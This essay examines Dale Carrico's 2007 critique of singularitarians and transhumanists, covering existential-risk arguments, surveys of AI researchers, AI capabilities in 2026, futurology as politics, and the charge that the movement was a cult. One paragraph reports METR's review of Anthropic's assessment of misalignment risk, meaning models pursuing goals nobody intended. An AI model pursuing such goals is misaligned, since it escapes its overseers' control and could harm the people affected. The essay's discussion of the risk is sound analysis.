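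The example also supports part of Carrico's case. Einstein's letter was a private warning that Germany might get the bomb first, and it helped to start the American programme. Fehlinger quoted Einstein as saying later that he would not have taken part in "opening this Pandora's box" if he had known that the fear was unjustified. Warning that someone else may build a dangerous machine first can speed up its construction, and Carrico had mocked the Institute for wanting to build a good "Robot God" before somebody else built a bad one. "Utilitarian" accepted the general point, writing that people should not discuss AI publicly if doing so sped up its development more than it led to useful precautions.

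### Existential risk

In his ten-point summary of Carrico's views, "Utilitarian" tried to separate disagreement about values from disagreement about probability. Nick Bostrom had argued that reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, should be an overwhelming priority because of what is at stake in the far future. "Utilitarian" found this convincing. He took Carrico to care more about solving immediate problems, and he wasn't troubled if that was why they disagreed. He also thought Carrico considered superintelligent AI less likely than he did over the next 25, 50 and 1,000 years. Evidence about AI could narrow this second disagreement, but it couldn't settle how much to care about people who will live in a thousand years.

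Carrico replied that he had no objection to democratic deliberation about risks, including existential ones. But he argued that talk of existential risk had taken on the tone of the "war on terror", with exaggerated threats that served to justify more police power and more public money for the rich in the name of defence. He also argued that people learn to solve future problems by solving present ones together. This is good advice for most problems, but it is less helpful for extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

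Fehlinger worried that people who believe the Singularity will decide humanity's whole future could justify anything in its name. "Utilitarian" called this "a big concern" but said it also arises with poverty. If $1,000 saves a life, someone who could embezzle $10 million and give it away faces a severe moral dilemma, because the money could save 10,000 lives.

To get better probability estimates, "Utilitarian" wanted a professional survey of AI researchers, like the ones conducted on global warming for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and offered to pay for it. Several such surveys have since been done. In one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Carrico had accused singularitarians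 of inventing the same figure. The researchers' estimates are also guesses, so he may be right that nobody knows the number, but many people who don't stand to gain from donations to the Institute now give a similar one.

### Carrico's claims in late 2026

AI has become far more capable than Carrico expected. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, working at high effort, scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often judges rate an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects as at least as good as a human professional's. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard,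 meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof's construction was completely new.

In September 2007, "Utilitarian" listed proofs of major open problems among the advances that might justify substantial work on AI safety, and AI has now solved one of these problems.

Carrico's forecasts did badly. With almost a year left of the twenty years he forecast, machines that do a good deal of skilled intellectual work are no longer science fiction. People built them on purpose, which was one of the two routes to superintelligence that he gave a probability close to zero. Fable 5.2 isn't a superintelligence in Anissimov's sense, since it still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects, but "never yet arrived" is now a weak argument. The new proof also shows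 that a machine can do original mathematics without a human body or anything like a gland, though human intelligence may still depend on both. By January 2016, Carrico himself was complaining that people such as Bostrom and Elon Musk took Yudkowsky seriously.

He was right about who would build such systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are large companies, and neither fits Tarleton's picture of a small group with modest resources. His prediction that the authorities would jail the Institute's staff remains untested, because the Institute never came close to building an AGI.

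The evidence on danger is less clear. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing goals nobody intended) was low. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It did not base that judgment on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

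A low risk in 2026 doesn't confirm the catastrophe Anissimov feared, and it can't show whether 5% is too high or whether an intelligence explosion is possible. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it may grow as they improve, which is roughly what singularitarians had argued. To reach its view, METR had to answer technical questions of the kind Tarleton had raised, about the models' capabilities and Anthropic's safeguards.

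### A rival forecast

Carrico's critique partly anticipates *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent being. Like Carrico, they want ordinary institutions to deal with AI's harms. But they also make their own forecast. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations are slow to change how they work, and they expect people to stay in control of it.

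They distinguish what AI can do from how widely people use it, so a gain in ability alone wouldn't refute them, but AI taking over most skilled work within a few years would. That outcome wouldn't refute Carrico's main argument, because he objected to the forecasting exercise itself, regardless of whether or how quickly AI spread. His critique is therefore compatible with almost any news about AI, but it gives little help to someone deciding how much to prepare.

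## The political argument and the charge of being a cult

Carrico thought futurist talk would do political harm even if the forecasts came true. On 26 October 2007, he wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology". He said he was mainly defending democracy, diversity, equity, sustainability and meaningful consent. He complained that a few people's picture of the future was pushing aside everyone else's say in it.

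### No such thing as "technology"

In the *Existenz* article, Carrico begins his seven distinctions by arguing that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular tools and techniques. People fund, sell, regulate, repair, misuse and throw these away, and they suit some people better than others. People stop noticing the old ones. Clothes, farmland and languages are all products of human technique, but hardly anyone calls them technology. Carrico quotes the futurist Jamais Cascio's joke that technology is "anything invented since you turned 13".

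If technology isn't one thing, it can't speed up as a whole, and it makes little sense to be for or against it. Some lines of research accelerate for a time as others stall or disappear. Carrico's political objection is that the general word "technology" hides the people involved. Someone who says that technology will lengthen our lives hasn't said who will pay for the research, who will get the treatment or who will bear the risks. Carrico borrows the critic Roland Barthes's idea of myth, a way of speaking that makes social arrangements look natural when people could change them.

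He treats "progress" and "enhancement" the same way. Progress is always towards some end, and people disagree about ends. Coaching that raises a pupil's exam marks may leave less time for learning to think critically, so whether it enhances the pupil depends on what education is for.

Two of Carrico's examples show why this matters. American senators who wanted to raise the ages for retirement and for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, cited futurologists on lengthening lives. Carrico objected that life expectancy at retirement was rising much more slowly than that for people who work for a living. The other example is automation, which was supposed to bring general prosperity and more leisure. Productivity did rise, but without strong unions or progressive taxation, most of the gains went to the richest. This example is especially good because the promised result still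 depended on politics even though the machines worked.

General words can still be useful. An economy consists of particular firms and households, yet it can grow or shrink. Carrico is also too quick to conclude that talk of destiny tends to help those already in power. Revolutionaries have often claimed that history was on their side, and some of them overthrew their rulers.

### Futurity and "The Future"

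Carrico wanted to protect futurity, the openness that exists because many people with different stakes are still making their shared world and none of them knows how it will turn out. He contrasts this with "The Future," a single destination that someone imagines based on their own hopes and fears. Carrico links futurity to Arendt's idea of natality, that every birth brings into the world someone who may start something unexpected. He accepts prediction and control in science and engineering but objects to treating history the same way.

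However, a forecast doesn't have to close off choices. People often forecast a disaster so that others will prevent it, and Carrico himself relied on such forecasts about the climate. When Roko compared transhumanists to the man in a ship's crow's nest, Carrico took this as a small elite placing itself above everyone else, but a lookout can warn the crew without steering the ship.

### Why he studied a marginal group

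Carrico found the same habit in mainstream futurology, from World Bank reports to TED talks, which deals in trends and scenarios. He argued that a trend is a story people tell about past events and then extend into the future, so that many forecasts are "prescriptions masquerading as descriptions". He thought a scenario was science fiction without the plot or the characters. He thought offering four scenarios instead of one was hardly better, because established institutions still chose the options.

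Superlative futurology, in his account, exaggerates further, promising endless life where an advertisement for anti-ageing cream promises younger skin. Carrico thought the extreme version made the common attitude easier to see. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, he wrote that the extropians had been more interesting as a symptom of the 1990s internet boom than for anything they did themselves. He also quoted Henry Ford, a thoroughly mainstream figure, who in 1929 expected aeroplanes, radio and film to lead to a "United States of the World".

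This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis about mainstream attitudes, but it is weak as a test. A small group may share some assumptions with the World Bank and still be unusual in most other respects. To show that the bank's staff think like transhumanists, Carrico would have needed to study the bank, but he gives its reports far less attention than he gives Anissimov.

### Harm without bad intentions

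Several transhumanists were hurt by the suggestion that they opposed democracy. Carrico (2007) answered in *Superlative Church* that the harm to democracy was "often more structural than intentional", so a person could sincerely believe in democracy and still weaken it. He argued that someone whose sense of self depends on one outcome will find it hard to discuss that outcome openly, and may come to prefer experts who promise to deliver it over a public that might not want it.

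Prisco denied that his hopes had any such effect. He said superintelligence was so distant that it had nothing to do with healthcare, network security or civil rights, and he saw no reason to let it affect his judgment of them. He told Carrico that they shared political commitments, and that even if he believed in Santa Claus, they could still agree about politics. Carrico replied that he had never denied this, but that he would object when the believers offered policy papers on elf toymaking as the answer to global poverty.

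Carrico gave two examples of distant hopes affecting present work. He cited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's argument that programmers who look forward to true AI write software that overrules its users, such as word processors that "correct" things that aren't mistakes. He also pointed to disputes over whether officials handing out money should take "nanotechnology" to mean current work at the nanoscale or Drexler's molecular machines. The funding example is much better, because the meaning of the word affects who gets funded. Automatic correction has a simpler explanation, which is that people make typing errors. Prisco expected real AI relatively soon and still hated the feature so much that he always switched it off.

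Prisco separated distant hopes from present politics too sharply. "Utilitarian" had argued that the chance of very long lives for today's children should affect health priorities now. If so, beliefs about the far future affect present politics, as Carrico said, but whether they do harm depends on how good they are.

James Hughes's left-wing, democratic transhumanism shows that the movement had room for politics like Carrico's. Carrico could correctly reply that a structural tendency allows for exceptions, but he never said how many exceptions would show that the tendency was weak.

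### Why he faulted bioconservatives too

Carrico also criticized people who oppose human enhancement in the name of nature, whom transhumanists call bioconservatives. In 2013 he argued that transhumanists wrongly assume that somebody has the authority to say what an improved human being is, and that bioconservatives make the same mistake about a normal one. Either way, an elite's ideal may override what informed and consenting people want for themselves, and he called both positions eugenic.

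Carrico's main example of a bioconservative was C. S. Lewis, whose *The Abolition of Man* warned that "man's power over nature" really means some people's power over others. Carrico agreed, but he thought Lewis then fell back on dogma about objective values, and he noted that Lewis had counted contraception among the threats to human dignity. He also observed that bioconservatives tend to believe futurists' boasts, since a technology that threatens human nature is only frightening if it might work.

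The word "eugenic" fits anyone who would impose an ideal body on other people, but it fits badly when a transhumanist wants only to give adults more choices. Anissimov described the aim in roughly those terms, as a much greater diversity of bodies than exists today.

### What he wanted instead

Carrico's slogan was that people should use technology to deepen democracy and use democracy to make sure technology benefits everyone. He defined democracy as everybody with a stake in a public decision having some say in it. For research, this meant public investment, with accountable representatives deciding what to fund, and costs, risks and benefits shared fairly among the people affected. He wanted scientists to explain their work well enough for those people to judge what was at stake, a demand he took from Arendt.

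In Carrico's programme, a basic income would protect people from exploitation, because nobody would have to accept bad terms to survive. It would also in effect pay citizens to write, edit, criticize and organize together online. He had accused singularitarians of ignoring this networked intelligence. His other priorities in October 2007 included neglected but treatable diseases, renewable energy and an end to war profiteering.

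He found a fuller economic model in Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Blue Mars*, and that month he adapted a long dialogue from it for the blog. In Robinson's model, workers own their firms and hire capital, and housing, healthcare, food and education do not depend on the market. Carrico recommended the model as a sensible alternative to libertarianism.

People can accept or reject all of this without having a view on superintelligence. Anissimov raised the difficult case for Carrico, in which the public freely chooses research he dislikes. He asked who Carrico would be to question a majority that voted to fund Yudkowsky's kind of AI and Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Carrico answered that he would be a citizen with a right to free speech. He said he would accept the decision and argue against it, or in an extreme case break the law openly and take the punishment. This is a good answer, and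 it also means public control of research wouldn't necessarily prevent anything he feared.

### An identity built on a forecast

Carrico used "Robot Cult" partly as an insult, but also because he thought transhumanists built their identity on a predicted outcome, deferred to gurus, and never changed their vision.

The argument about identity became personal under *Superlative Church*. Prisco objected to Carrico's tone and language, which he found needlessly insulting, and said this was separate from the argument about ideas. He then compared Carrico's "RobotGodphobia" to homophobia, saying that both exclude people from politics because of a personal preference unrelated to politics. He added that he was not comparing how much the two groups suffered.

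Carrico, who is gay, replied that Prisco had just proved Carrico's point by treating disagreement about AI as an attack on his own identity. Anne Corwin, who still saw some value in the transhumanist label, largely agreed with Carrico on this. She wrote that she knew of nobody who had been beaten up for believing in AI, and that most transhumanists were educated and financially secure.

Prisco was still right about the tone. Carrico said he was describing general tendencies, and that people who felt insulted had chosen to apply the description to themselves. But "cultist" describes a person, and he used such words about people he named. By 2013 he was more careful, and acknowledged that what a critic considers close reading may feel like hate speech to a member of the group.

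Corwin was also a counterexample to the complaint about identity. She had come across transhumanism, thought it was "sort of like secular humanism, but with life extension", and casually adopted the name. She said she readily rejected any views that were supposed to go with it if she disagreed with them. "Utilitarian" argued that Carrico shouldn't apply "Robot Cultist" to everyone who thinks that strong AI is possible, likely this century and very important. Some of those people show no sign of cultish behaviour, and that definition would make them cultists just for holding those views about AI.

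### Gurus

Jim Fehlinger followed *The Guru Papers*, by Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad, in defining a cult as a group whose leader nobody can challenge and whose members consider that leader infallible. He mainly suspected Yudkowsky of being such a leader. Fehlinger quoted an email in which, he said, Anissimov wrote that a press article had annoyed Yudkowsky partly because Yudkowsky was "used to being worshipped". If the quotation is accurate, it is worrying that a supporter would say this so casually, but one remark can't show that nobody could challenge Yudkowsky.

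"Utilitarian" replied that it was hard to find a single guru in a field that included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who criticized one another substantially. He admitted that some of them had fans who were too uncritical. He called the AI developer Ben Goertzel's claims about quick success ridiculous. He also hoped the Singularity Institute would attract so much talent that Yudkowsky's own later contributions would matter relatively little, which a devoted follower would be unlikely to want. By Kramer and Alstad's definition, transhumanism as a whole was not a cult, although a smaller circle within it might have been.

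Carrico's quarrel with Yudkowsky himself is harder to judge. On 31 October, Carrico mentioned recent exchanges in which Yudkowsky "seemed to imagine himself a latter-day avatar of Orwell", but this description is hostile and includes none of Yudkowsky's words. Yudkowsky did have George Orwell in mind that autumn. His essay *Rationality and the English Language* had appeared on 12 September, and a summary reposted by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Rationality and the English Language* says that Orwell opposed using words to obscure meaning. Yudkowsky may have made the same complaint to Carrico about his prose, which would have been an obvious target, but this is a guess.

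That December, Yudkowsky wrote about cults and gurus in general. "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" argues that any group with a purpose tends to become more cultish unless its members keep resisting. "The Litany Against Gurus", dated 18 December, is a short poem in which a teacher tells a pupil to rival and surpass him. These sensible warnings show that he took the danger seriously, but they don't show how his readers treated him, because followers may admire a leader for giving such warnings.

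### A vision unchanged for two decades

Carrico found it comical that people who predicted incomprehensible change had been describing the same change for "two decades and counting". He traced it from Marc Stiegler's 1989 short story "The Gentle Seduction" through Ed Regis's book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) to Damien Broderick's *The Spike*. The recurring promises were strong AI, nanotechnology, very long life and the copying of minds into computers.

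The physicist Richard Jones, then a senior adviser on nanotechnology to Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, made a similar complaint in calmer language. As Carrico quotes him, Jones worried that transhumanists had "just one fixed vision" and couldn't imagine the many other possible futures. He blamed group-think and wishful thinking for their attachment to Drexler's version of nanotechnology. He also thought discussions that jumped straight to the most radical outcome left no room for democratic influence on how a technology developed.

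Anissimov replied that only a minority of transhumanists were attached to a particular outcome, and he advised them to drop that attachment at once. Carrico doubted that much of the transhumanist identity would survive if they did.

Fehlinger, an ally of Carrico, supplied the best evidence against the charge. He described three stages in Yudkowsky's thinking over ten years. At first, Yudkowsky thought humanity's purpose was to give birth to a superior intelligence, whether or not people survived. Later, he expected AI to rescue humanity from its other problems. By 2007, he saw AI itself as the main danger. Fehlinger despised the later stages and missed the grandeur of the first, but Yudkowsky had changed his mind about something important, going from welcoming a machine that might replace humanity to trying to prevent one. An anonymous commenter gave an ordinary reason for the change. Yudkowsky,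 the commenter said, had realized that the idea of a morality independent of all moral agents was incoherent, and without such a morality, superintelligence alone would not guarantee good behaviour.

The list of technologies stayed much the same for twenty years, though at least one leading singularitarian reversed his view of the most important item on it. The lack of change doesn't make the technologies any less likely, though it may be a sign of poor imagination.

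### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

A better test of the charge came in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)" on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Karnofsky took the technical case seriously and found it weak. He argued that even an AI designed to be "Friendly" would be extremely dangerous if its designers had made a mistake, and that the Institute had neglected the possibility of AI that works as a tool rather than acting on its own.

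Karnofsky's criticisms of the organization are closer to Carrico's. He thought its staff believed, without good grounds, that they were more rational than other people. He saw few impressive endorsements and few ways for the staff to find out if they were going wrong. This partly supports Carrico, because a group that is sure it reasons better than outsiders can easily justify ignoring them.

The response is harder to reconcile with a cult, because people with a leader they consider infallible don't usually concede this much to a critic in public. The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. Yudkowsky defended his position on tool AI in a separate reply. However, the exchange took place almost five years after Carrico's main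 attacks, and the Institute may have been less open to criticism in 2007.

### Later versions of the critique

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, published "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements have helped drive the race to build AGI, and they trace the movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenics. Like Carrico, they object to an elite pursuing its own utopia while other people suffer the harms. The resemblance is strong, but it doesn't show that they got the argument from him.

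Their targets had far more money and influence than the bloggers of 2007, so power is a more urgent question in their version. The grouping also creates a problem that Carrico had already faced with Hughes and Corwin. People who share a label, or a few friends and funders, can disagree about most things, so a critic has to show that a particular person holds the view under attack.

Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, makes a similar argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Like Carrico, he sees a promise of salvation in Silicon Valley's plans for the future and thinks that promise serves the very rich. But Becker also argues at length that many of the plans, such as settling Mars, won't work. He could therefore be wrong about the engineering, a risk Carrico mostly avoided, but readers who doubt his politics can still check his technical claims.
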